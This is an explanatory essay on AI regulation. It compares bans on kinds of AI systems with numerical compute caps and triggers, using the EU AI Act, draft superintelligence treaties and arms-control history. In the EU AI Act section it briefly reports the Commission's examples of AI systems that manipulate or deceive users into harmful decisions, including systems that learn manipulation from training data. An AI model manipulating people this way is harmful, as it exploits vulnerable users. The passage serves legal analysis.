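# Banning categories of AI systems versus capping quantities of AI capability

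## What a ban, a cap and a trigger are

A law can restrict artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. It can ban a kind of system that it describes, or it can cap a measurable quantity. The European Union's AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The wording of this ban, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes online, contains no number. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with a cap. The draft treaty forbids any training run (the computation that produces or alters an AI model) that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

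The European rule depends on a system's purpose, so an employer who runs a small emotion-reading program on one laptop breaks it, but a company can train a giant model for some other purpose without doing so. The treaty's training limit depends on size. It allows small models for any purpose and prohibits very large ones, even those meant only for translation, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception. The European prohibition has applied since February 2025, whereas Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

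### Numbers that forbid and numbers that do not

A ban forbids every system, ability or use of a described kind, whatever its size. A cap forbids going above a stated amount of something measurable. A trigger is also a stated amount, but crossing it only starts duties such as reporting or testing. Everyday usage is looser. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, is a cap by this definition, because it limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

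Caps and triggers look alike in a statute because both are written as figures, and people call both "thresholds". According to the European Commission, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) poses "systemic risks" if its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It may still sell the model, and it may ask the Commission to lift the presumption. The figure is therefore a trigger, like most of the compute figures now in law. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) favor using compute figures this way, as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer study. The final choice of precautions would then depend on what the study finds.

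The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has two thresholds. Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report a training run beforehand and open its code and data to review; above 10^24, the run is illegal. The lower threshold is more like a licence than a pure trigger, because inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing. Other treaty drafts also have intermediate forms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one by Tolga Bilge that would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and forbid it to everyone above 2.5 × 10^25. Miotti and Wasil (2023) call their limit a cap in their title, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Where a proposal doesn't label its limit, the reader has to check what happens when a developer crosses it.

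Nearly all of these figures measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training means repeatedly adjusting a huge set of internal values, called parameters, while the model works through data. The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations that hardware performs each second. Heim and Koessler give the example of one NVIDIA A100, a processor for AI work, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a week would take about 5,300 of these chips at full speed. In real training runs, chips operate below their rated speed. Scher and colleagues assume half the rated speed, at which 16 of the newer H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach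 10^24. Training compute normally excludes inference compute, the computation that a trained model uses when it runs.

### What a rule can attach to

Compute is only one of the things a lawmaker can regulate. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) sorts the options into how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. Existing rules and bills suggest five options: an input such as compute or data, an ability, a behaviour, a use, and a finished product.

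The clearest example of a ban on abilities is still a bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would prohibit anyone in the United States from developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A recent example of a ban on products is an amendment to the European Union's AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

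| What the rule attaches to | Example | Form | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute (EU AI Act) | Trigger | Law |
| An ability | Matching or exceeding human cognition across a broad range of tasks (Sanders and Casar) | Ban | Bill |
| A behaviour | Manipulating people into decisions that cause significant harm (EU AI Act) | Ban | Law |
| A use | Inferring emotions at work or in education (EU AI Act) | Ban | Law |
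| A finished product | Systems that generate non-consensual intimate material (EU amendment of 2026) | Ban | Law |

This sorting is rough, since one could also describe the image generator in the last row by its ability. The AI Act also prohibits systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security camera footage. That rule is partly about data, the other main input, and partly about a use.

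The distinction between uses and abilities matters more than the others. A use-based ban forbids using AI for a stated purpose. The law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the example of a call centre, which may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions because the prohibition covers only workplaces and education. Using the same software on its own staff would be illegal. A capability-based ban forbids systems able to do a stated thing, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Under the bill by Sanders and Casar, a superintelligent system would break the law even if it sat idle on a company's servers, and so would a system that somebody could "easily" modify into one.

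What a rule regulates also determines how early it can take effect. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate the compute for a training run before starting it. A system's abilities can be observed only during or after training, and its uses come later still. This is a strong reason to regulate inputs such as compute for someone who fears that a certain system would be dangerous merely by existing, but a weak one for someone worried about emotion tracking in offices, where the harm begins with the use.

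All five objects concern the technology, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the most demanding rules on advanced AI apply to companies instead, for example those whose yearly spending on AI research passes a set sum. That threshold would also be a trigger, measured in money rather than computation.

Bans and caps can overlap. A cap of zero is a ban, since a treaty that permitted no training compute would forbid training. A category can also include a number in its definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which lasted until January 2025, created a category of "dual-use foundation models" and described it partly by dangers, such as making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, until officials wrote a detailed definition,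 the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Models above these thresholds were subject only to reporting duties, so the thresholds were triggers.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues combines a ban with a cap. Its opening article sets out the treaty's purpose by banning artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that capability, a further clause gives inspectors a cap to enforce by treating any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

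### Four questions to ask of any rule

Because the forms mix like this, knowing whether a rule is a ban or a cap is not enough to judge whether it is a good one. It is more useful to ask whether it is clear what the rule covers, whether anyone can check compliance, whether people can get around it, and whether it covers the harm. Most countries have both a speed limit and a ban on dangerous driving, and comparing the two helps show how the answers can differ.

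Definitional clarity is how far competent readers agree on whether a given system falls under a rule. Two drivers will agree that a speed of 34 is over a limit of 30, but they may disagree about whether overtaking on a bend was dangerous. The EU prohibitions are partly open to the second kind of disagreement. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur advises in *Prohibited practices* that applying them takes a case-by-case assessment. Vague rules do harm even if nobody ends up in court, since cautious companies give up things the law allows and others break it without meaning to.

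A numerical threshold still requires someone to decide what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute spent on generating artificial training data, and whether work repeated after a crash counts twice. Heim and Koessler would count only the large initial training run, while the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues also includes later fine-tuning. Whether a model near the threshold is legal could therefore depend on which definition applies. A legislature can settle these questions in the text of the law, which leaves much less to argue about than a word like "manipulative" does.

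Verification means checking by someone other than the regulated party, such as a health inspector who visits a restaurant rather than relying on its own cleaning log. Compute use is easier to verify than emotion inference. Heim and Koessler note that the companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without disclosing proprietary details. Emotion inference has no comparable measurement, so an inspector would have to find out what office software does with the faces or voices it records, and why the employer bought it.

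A rule that is clear and easy to check may still be easy to escape. Reclassification means describing or redesigning a system so that it falls outside a rule while doing much the same thing, as when a bar registers as a private club to avoid licensing hours. The EU's emotion rule leaves room for this because, according to CMS, it does not cover the detection of pain or fatigue. A supplier whose cameras detect both tiredness and irritation therefore has an obvious reason to market them as detecting tiredness. Scher and colleagues worry about redesign. They argue that a treaty prohibiting only machine learning might push researchers towards a new method that falls outside the definition and still leads to superintelligence. A numerical limit is simpler to avoid, because a developer can stop just below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to have an incentive to do this, and regulators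 to respond with audits that take up everyone's time and add little safety.

The last question, whether the rule catches the harm, is hardest for compute figures because compute is not itself harmful. It is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule is really about, much as a minimum drinking age stands in for maturity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they would rather limit what systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, and compute is what they can measure. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes two layers of substitution, with compute standing in for capability and capability standing in for risk. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, likewise call capability an imperfect proxy, so a rule based on measured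 abilities removes only one layer. An imperfect proxy can still be usable. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticize compute figures, grant that the law uses proxies all the time, but they object that this one is getting worse as developers find other ways to make models more capable.

A rule that fits its purpose poorly can be over-inclusive, catching harmless systems, or under-inclusive, missing harmful ones. A speed limit of 30 catches a careful driver doing 35 on an empty road but misses an exhausted one weaving at 28. Changing the limit mostly trades one error for the other. Heim and Koessler observe that a low compute threshold may catch too many systems and a high one may miss too many.

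Descriptions can also cover too much or too little. Schuett's example of covering too much is a rule for machines that can physically manipulate their surroundings, which would include both industrial robots and vending machines. The EU's emotion rule covers too little, at least for anyone who thinks the harm lies in employers monitoring moods at all. According to CMS, the rule excludes systems that infer emotions from written text, so it would not cover software that scans staff emails for signs of discontent.

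Schuett examined definitions based on technical method, use and ability, and judged that only those based on use avoid over-inclusion and that none avoids under-inclusion. The suggested remedy is to combine elements, as in a rule for police facial recognition systems built with a particular training method. Combining elements spares more harmless systems, but it also lets a developer avoid the rule by changing any one of them.

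## The arguments for each kind of limit, and what arms control shows

Every ban or cap misses some harmful systems or catches some harmless ones, so lawmakers need other reasons to choose between them. Most of those reasons come from arms control, where governments have been trying both for a century.

### The case for a ban

The argument for a ban is strong when something is wrong in any amount. A quota for sexual images of children, for example, would imply that some of them were acceptable. The argument is weaker when the thing also has a good use. Chlorine disinfects drinking water but can also be used to suffocate soldiers. Only the second use is wrong, and an inspector who measures how much chlorine someone has can't measure what they intend to do with it. Governments also disagree about what is intolerable. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has 95 signatories, none of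 which possesses nuclear weapons, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

Bans may also be easier to agree on. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) considered why the armies of the Second World War held back from using poison gas. The enemies could not negotiate, so each had to guess which limit the other would recognise. Allowing "some gas" meant settling how much, where and under what circumstances. The armies might have used it only on soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these limits might have been fairer to both sides. But neither side could know which one the other had in mind, whereas "no gas" was simple enough for both to think of. Schelling concluded that an agreement reached without full communication needs terms that differ in kind from the alternatives and "cannot simply be a matter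 of degree".

A ban on a whole category also makes a breach easy to notice. In Korea the United States used no atomic weapons, and Schelling thought a limit on their size would have been much harder to keep. The United States sent the French in Indochina equipment but no people. If it had sent a few ground troops, it could not have shown convincingly how many more would follow. Both sides are also more likely to keep an existing line because they fear that, without it, they may not find another in time.

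Schelling's argument is mainly about enemies who can't talk to each other. Diplomats drafting a treaty can spend years negotiating how much, where and when, and then write down the answer, although Schelling suspected that conspicuous solutions attract them too. One of Schelling's examples also complicates the contrast between limits of kind and limits of degree. The thirty-eighth parallel in Korea, which Schelling called a powerful focus for a stalemate, is defined by a number. A number can apparently serve as a limit if it is conspicuous enough, and 10^24 might be, unlike 3.7 × 10^24.

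Advocates of bans also hope for stigma, which can restrain governments that courts cannot reach. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI governance with earlier arms control, describes powerful taboos against chemical and biological weapons. It also describes these weapons as unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional ones, which could replace them for most military purposes. The taboo therefore developed around weapons that armies could largely do without. Schelling, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, notes that the European participants in World War II had all signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war. He attributes their restraint on gas to the threat of retaliation in kind, with the protocol giving them a limit they could keep if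 they chose.

### The case for a cap

Numerical limits are attractive mainly because they are exact. Scher and colleagues defend the figures in their draft AI treaty partly by arguing that a number prevents disputes about what words mean. But a number is exact only about what it measures, so a treaty's count of FLOP can be perfectly accurate while the danger per FLOP rises.

A numerical limit is also easy to change. Under the same draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could alter the training limits at once if delay threatened security, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the treaty by Miotti and Wasil would have governments review its limit at least once a year. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an encouraging precedent. It first required industrial countries to halve their use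 of the main ozone-depleting gases, and later amendments cut the permitted amount to zero, so the cap became a ban. Finke reports that no state has withdrawn from it.

The drawback of flexibility is that whoever can lower a limit can usually raise it too. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy any formal condition for relaxing a compute cap, whether or not the danger has passed. Others might try to keep the cap in place after it stops being useful. A ban at least has no figure for lobbyists to haggle over, although they can still haggle over exceptions.

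Regulators can also check some numbers, including compute, before any harm occurs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that if they wait to see what a system can do, a thief may already have copied it. But checking a number can expose other information. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) discusses work by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is so rare when arms races are so expensive. They argue that an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal information that threatens the inspected state's security, so a government may prefer to pay for the race. Bans face the same problem, but a cap adds to it because inspectors have to examine a stock that its owner may lawfully keep.

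Lastly, the parties to a cap need not agree about what is evil. Scher and colleagues expect that some governments would support a halt because they fear mass unemployment or misuse, even if they do not worry about AI escaping human control. But the parties must agree on how much each may have. Unequal limits create resentment, and the same limit for everyone hurts the leader most. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed limit would give up the American lead in AI.

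### Deciding in advance or case by case

Part of the disagreement is about when to decide what is allowed. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules, whose content lawmakers settle before anyone acts, from standards, whose content a court or agency supplies afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on dangerous driving is a standard. Rules usually take more effort to write, because lawmakers must work out good answers for situations that may never arise. Standards take more effort to apply, because drivers must guess how a judge would rule and judges must decide each case afresh.

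The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose a good rule costs $1 million more to write than a standard, but each case costs $20,000 less to settle under the rule. The rule pays for itself after 50 cases.

Caps and bans don't correspond neatly to rules and standards, because a ban can be either. "No gas" is a rule that leaves a judge very little to interpret, while the EU's ban on harmful manipulation is closer to a standard. Kaplow also separated the timing of a decision from the amount of detail in the law. A list of forty forbidden chemicals is complicated, but it is still a rule because its drafters decided everything in advance.

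Kaplow's reasoning poses a problem for compute caps. Thousands of employers might buy software that reads emotions, which makes a detailed rule worth writing. Very few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and Belfield estimated in 2024 that they did so only once or twice a year. With so few runs, examining each one might cost less than writing a detailed rule. Judging a run afterwards would be useless if the harm were irreversible, but a regulator can also judge it beforehand by deciding whether to license it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors do this for training runs between its two thresholds.

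### Warships by the ton

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set exact limits and left the counting to the parties. The official text, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships (the largest warships) each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches in calibre. Most smaller warships could be up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches.

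The United States, Britain and Japan had to disable their surplus capital ships within six months and finish disposing of them within eighteen. Each government reported the tonnage of its new ships to the others, and no inspectors checked the figures.

Even tonnage needed a definition. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, explains that the negotiators settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and food but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. No ship ever went to sea in that condition, but the compromise reduced the disadvantage of American ships, which had to carry more fuel than Italian ones.

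The treaty stopped a battleship race between Britain and the United States. Competition then moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the total. Navies built so many ships at the limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns that historians call them "treaty cruisers". A further treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited the totals as well. According to Naval Gazing (2019), it allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and set separate tonnage totals for light cruisers with guns of up to 6.1 inches. Japan built its Mogami class with 6.1-inch guns and later replaced them with 8-inch ones. Naval Gazing describes these ships as probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit.

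The ratio damaged the Washington treaty more than cheating did. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace growing opposition among officers, especially on the Naval General Staff, which led to a violent clash within the navy over the London treaty. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. Finke still counts the Washington treaty as a relative success, which seems fair because it held back battleship building for over a decade, even though several parties broke its letter or spirit.

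### Nuclear tests at 150 kilotons and at zero

Governments have tried both a cap and a ban on underground nuclear tests. The treaty of 1963 had left these tests legal because, as Scher and colleagues note, they were hard to detect. In 1974 the Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped them at 150 kilotons. The figure could hardly have been clearer, but American scientists had no instrument at the Soviet test site and had to work out the size of an explosion from distant tremors. The formula has roughly this form:

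magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The value of *a* depends on the rock. American experience came largely from Nevada, and the harder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmitted the waves more efficiently, so an explosion there looked bigger from abroad. If *b* is 0.75 and the analyst sets *a* too low by 0.3, the estimated yield is about 2.5 times too high, and a legal 150-kiloton test looks like a 375-kiloton one.

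In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations of the treaty, while many seismologists thought the evidence was consistent with compliance. The two governments had expected this kind of problem and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. They then agreed on a protocol that included on-site measurement, and the treaty finally entered into force in 1990.

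The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, so a breach can be proved without estimating the explosion's yield. Its worldwide monitoring network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was probably under one kiloton.

The hard cases under this treaty are very small explosions. It does not define a nuclear explosion, and weapons scientists can run experiments that release less nuclear energy than a few kilograms of ordinary explosive, too little for seismometers in other countries to detect. The United States has accused Russia of secret tests that produced some yield, which Russia denies. A total ban therefore removed the dispute over whether tests exceeded 150 kilotons but left one over how small a test other countries can detect. The treaty has not entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United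 States and China, have not ratified it.

### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines what it bans by purpose. It forbids states to make or keep microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Because it contains no list, it covers organisms not yet discovered or engineered. The weakness is that a laboratory may need the same anthrax culture for a vaccine as for a weapon, and the convention provides for no routine inspections that might show which one it is making.

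The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding part of it in nominally civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, later admitted that the country had violated the convention. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats the convention as a warning that agreements on military AI may bring little security without credible verification.

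The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bans by purpose, although the Soviet programme might suggest that such bans fail. It prohibits toxic chemicals unless they are for permitted purposes, in types and quantities that fit those purposes. It also lists specific chemicals and sets numerical thresholds, including a cap and a trigger. Under the cap, a state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as sarin, for research, medicine or protection against attack. The trigger requires a government to declare to the treaty organisation any factory that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of certain common industrial chemicals.

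Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can compare states' declarations with what they find. States have declared 97 former chemical weapons production facilities, according to Scher and colleagues, and in 2023 the treaty organisation confirmed that the last declared stockpiles had been destroyed.

The convention's ban by purpose also covers chemicals that its lists miss. Chlorine is not listed, but Syrian forces broke the convention when they used it as a weapon. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018 was not listed either, and governments added its family of chemicals the following year. Inspection prevented neither attack, which shows its limits. Still, the contrast with the Soviet germ programme suggests that the lack of inspection did more harm there than the treaty's wording. Limits on quantity would have helped less with germs than with chemicals,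 because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous stock of bacteria from a single vial.

### What carries over to AI

A trained model is like the vial, because anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. Training a large model is more like running a chemical plant, because it takes a lot of equipment that inspectors can find. *The Tragedy of Productivity* rates software as hard to observe and large-scale compute as partly observable. Belfield is more hopeful about the equipment, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas the goods covered by international nuclear export controls each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

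The history of poison gas is a less encouraging precedent, because armies had substitutes for gas, whereas a government that gave up advanced AI would lose something useful in peace as well as war. Largely for this reason, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) expected broad bans on AI to fail, though it holds that arms control works better with clear lines. *The Manhattan Trap* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that arms control has its best chance when inspectors can easily tell the forbidden technology from permitted ones and when the forbidden technology is not closely integrated into the economy and the armed forces, and that AI in general meets neither condition well. It makes a possible exception for superintelligence, because governments might accept inspections they would otherwise refuse if a race to build it would defeat their own purposes.

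However, a ban on superintelligence would not necessarily be as simple as "no gas". Soldiers can tell whether a shell contains gas, but matching human ability "across a broad range of tasks" is a matter of degree. A ban in those words could therefore produce the disputes that Schelling expected from "some gas".

The protocol against blinding laser weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite, may be the closest precedent for forbidding something before anyone relies on it. It prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. But it does not stop anyone from testing such a laser or building one by accident, and Scher and colleagues fear that kind of accident with AI.

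A compute cap becomes less effective as developers learn to build more capable AI with the same compute. Tonnage limits had a milder version of this problem, because naval designers learned to get more fighting power from each ton. Finke assumes that better data and algorithms would keep AI advancing even under a cap set below today's usual training runs. Keeping capability constant would therefore mean lowering the cap or, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, also restricting research.

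If safety research succeeded, the parties would instead want to raise the cap, but the precedents offer little guidance. Finke surveyed major arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for deciding that the treaty had achieved its purpose and should end. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. States could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

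How much verification states will accept is harder to predict. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found many similarities between verifying nuclear and AI agreements, such as the need to protect secrets while counting items that have civilian uses. It predicted that states would tolerate less intrusion over AI than over nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a fairly low priority at the time, but suggested this might change as the risks became more pressing.

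The treaties that worked also survived some cheating. Cruisers that exceeded the weight limit did not start a war, and Washington and Moscow could forgive a nuclear test slightly over the agreed size. Scher and colleagues do not think an agreement on superintelligence could survive similar violations, because they believe a single successful attempt to build it, by anyone, could be fatal. They cite precedents to show that governments can adopt measures like theirs, but acknowledge that this does not prove the measures would work.

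## How the EU AI Act defines its prohibited practices

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, the main working example of AI bans, bans mostly by purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Unlike arms control treaties, which restrain armies, it restrains employers, schools, app makers and the police. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

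*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025) is the fullest account of what Article 5 means, with more than 130 pages of explanation and worked examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The ten prohibitions

Article 5 began with eight prohibitions. Each contains a word or an exception that somebody has to interpret before the rule yields an answer.

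| What the Act forbids AI systems to do | What calls for judgement |
|---|---|
| Manipulate or deceive people into harmful decisions | "Significant harm" |
| Exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | "Significant harm" |
| Score people on their behaviour or personality, leading to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did | "Unjustified or disproportionate" |
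| Predict that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | "Solely" |
| Build facial recognition databases by scraping faces from the internet or security cameras | "Untargeted" |
| Infer emotions at work or in education | Exceptions for medical and safety reasons |
| Sort people by bodily data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | An exemption for side features that are "strictly necessary" to another service |
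| Identify people remotely and live in public places for law enforcement | Exceptions where use is "strictly necessary" |

Two more prohibitions began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Lawmakers wrote them with "nudifier" apps in mind, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises the first as covering AI that generates or alters realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material. Apparently, neither would cover a realistic nude of an invented adult.

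Even this prohibition involves a question of degree. Altering an existing image does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the intimate parts shown nor changes the nature of any sexual activity, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Correcting the colours of a nude photograph is therefore not manipulation. Shrinking someone's swimsuit may be, because it can expose more of their intimate parts.

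A company that breaks any of the ten rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €7 billion. The European Commission concludes that regulators should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the Act's heaviest fines and because violations seriously interfere with other people's freedom.

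Most of the prohibitions cover selling a system, putting it into service and using it. The rule on live identification covers only use, so a company may sell the police a system that they are rarely allowed to use. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, Article 5 prohibits practices rather than technology, and this matters most for general-purpose systems. A chatbot that can read emotions from a voice is not illegal just because an employer might use it on staff. The European Commission expects the chatbot's provider to forbid that use in the contract and to act if it learns of it, while the employer remains responsible for obeying the law.

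### Manipulation and the size of the harm

The ban on manipulation applies only if several conditions are all met. The system must use a subliminal technique, such as an image shown too briefly for the viewer to notice, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one. The technique must have the aim or effect of distorting someone's behaviour by "appreciably" impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. The decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

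The ban on manipulation and deception can apply even if nobody intended the system to manipulate or deceive. The European Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they improve its performance. An ordinary chatbot error usually does not count as deception if the company has warned users about such errors, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive settings such as health care and elections.

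One of the Commission's clear examples of a prohibited practice is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise without rest or water. The Act prohibits the chatbot if some users can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, even if its maker only wanted to promote healthy living.

A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking changes behaviour by a method that the Act names, but it is clearly outside the ban, only because it does not meet the harm condition. The Commission reasons that the discomfort of quitting is temporary and that the benefits to health outweigh it.

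Companion apps, which imitate a friend or partner, are much harder to classify. The Commission's examples of harm include an app whose emotional cues make users dependent and encourage addiction-like behaviour, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour. It also lists, among systems outside the ban, an app whose humanlike design makes users "more engaged" but isn't likely to cause unhealthy attachment. The same app could fit both descriptions, either with different users or with one user at different times.

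To decide whether harm is significant, the European Commission suggests considering how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or accumulates. Bruises and passing discomfort normally don't qualify, while serious injury does. Psychological harm is harder to measure because it can build up slowly. The authorities would normally consider how the technique affects an average member of the group it targets, a test borrowed from consumer law. If the manipulation is highly personalised, they may consider its effect on particular individuals.

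"Significant harm" therefore works rather like a cap with no stated figure. Lawmakers could have set one, such as a maximum number of hours a day on a companion app. Companies would then have known exactly what was allowed, but hours are a poor proxy for harm. A lonely person may benefit from chatting all afternoon, while a single short conversation can push someone in crisis towards suicide.

### Emotions at work and in education

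An employer who uses AI to infer employees' emotions breaks the emotion rule even if nobody is harmed. The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the rule: the science is doubtful, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and workers and students are in a weak position to object.

The European Commission reads most of the conditions broadly. "Workplace" includes a shop floor, a car and a video call, and the rule protects volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. The rule applies only to systems that work from biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or of how someone moves, speaks or types. It therefore covers software that infers anger from the rhythm of an employee's typing.

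The Act clearly bans using emotion recognition to assess job applicants. It clearly allows exam software that tracks students' eyes to see whether they are looking at forbidden notes, because the software doesn't infer how they feel. If the supplier adds a feature that flags anxious students, the school can no longer use the software to monitor exams. Similarly, the Commission says a broadcaster may use AI to count how often its presenters smile, but not to infer that they are happy.

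The ban is harder to apply to stress monitoring. It covers anxiety, which is an emotion, but not fatigue, which is a physical state, and a wristband that measures heart rate might be used to infer either. Under the European Commission's reading, an employer may not use the wristband to track anxiety in an office but might be allowed to if the worker operates dangerous machines or handles dangerous chemicals. The safety exception protects life and health, not property, and any use must be strictly necessary, proportionate and limited in time and scale. The Act does not specify how dangerous a machine must be for the exception to apply.

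The medical exception is narrow. It could cover a tool that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' feelings, but the Commission would not let an employer screen staff for burnout or depression, even though depression is a medical condition. This makes sense if the rule is meant to keep such information away from employers.

In another example, the Commission would let a call centre analyse employees' emotions for their own training, provided that the results never reach personnel managers or affect anyone's promotion. Article 5 contains no exception for training, so a court that reads the text strictly might well disagree.

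### Live identification by the police

The last of the original bans concerns systems that identify people at a distance, without their active participation, by comparing their faces, voices or other features with a database. This excludes passport gates, because the traveller steps up to the camera and the system only checks that the face matches the document. The ban covers live use for law enforcement in places open to the public, by the police or by a company acting on their behalf.

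There are three exceptions:

- searching for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of serious crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned

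Before police can use any of these exceptions, a member state must pass a law allowing the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use. According to the European Commission, in an emergency the police can seek approval within 24 hours of starting, but they must delete all the data if approval is refused.

The guidelines give an example of a clear violation in which police set up live recognition cameras in a neighbourhood for a weekend to catch a burglar, using pictures that resemble a witness description. The search has a target, a place and a time limit, but burglary is not on the list of qualifying crimes, although organised or armed robbery is. A hotel may use live recognition to greet important guests without breaking this rule, because that is not law enforcement. A shopping centre looking for shoplifters on its own account is also outside the ban, unless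 the police have entrusted it with the search.

The meaning of "live" is less certain. The Act treats a search after a short delay as live, so that police cannot avoid the rule by waiting a moment, but it does not define the "significant" delay that would take a search outside the rule. The European Commission suggests that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place. If an officer secretly photographs someone with a phone and immediately submits the picture to a database, the Commission says only that this "may" break the rule, depending on the circumstances. Running the same search the next morning would presumably not break it.

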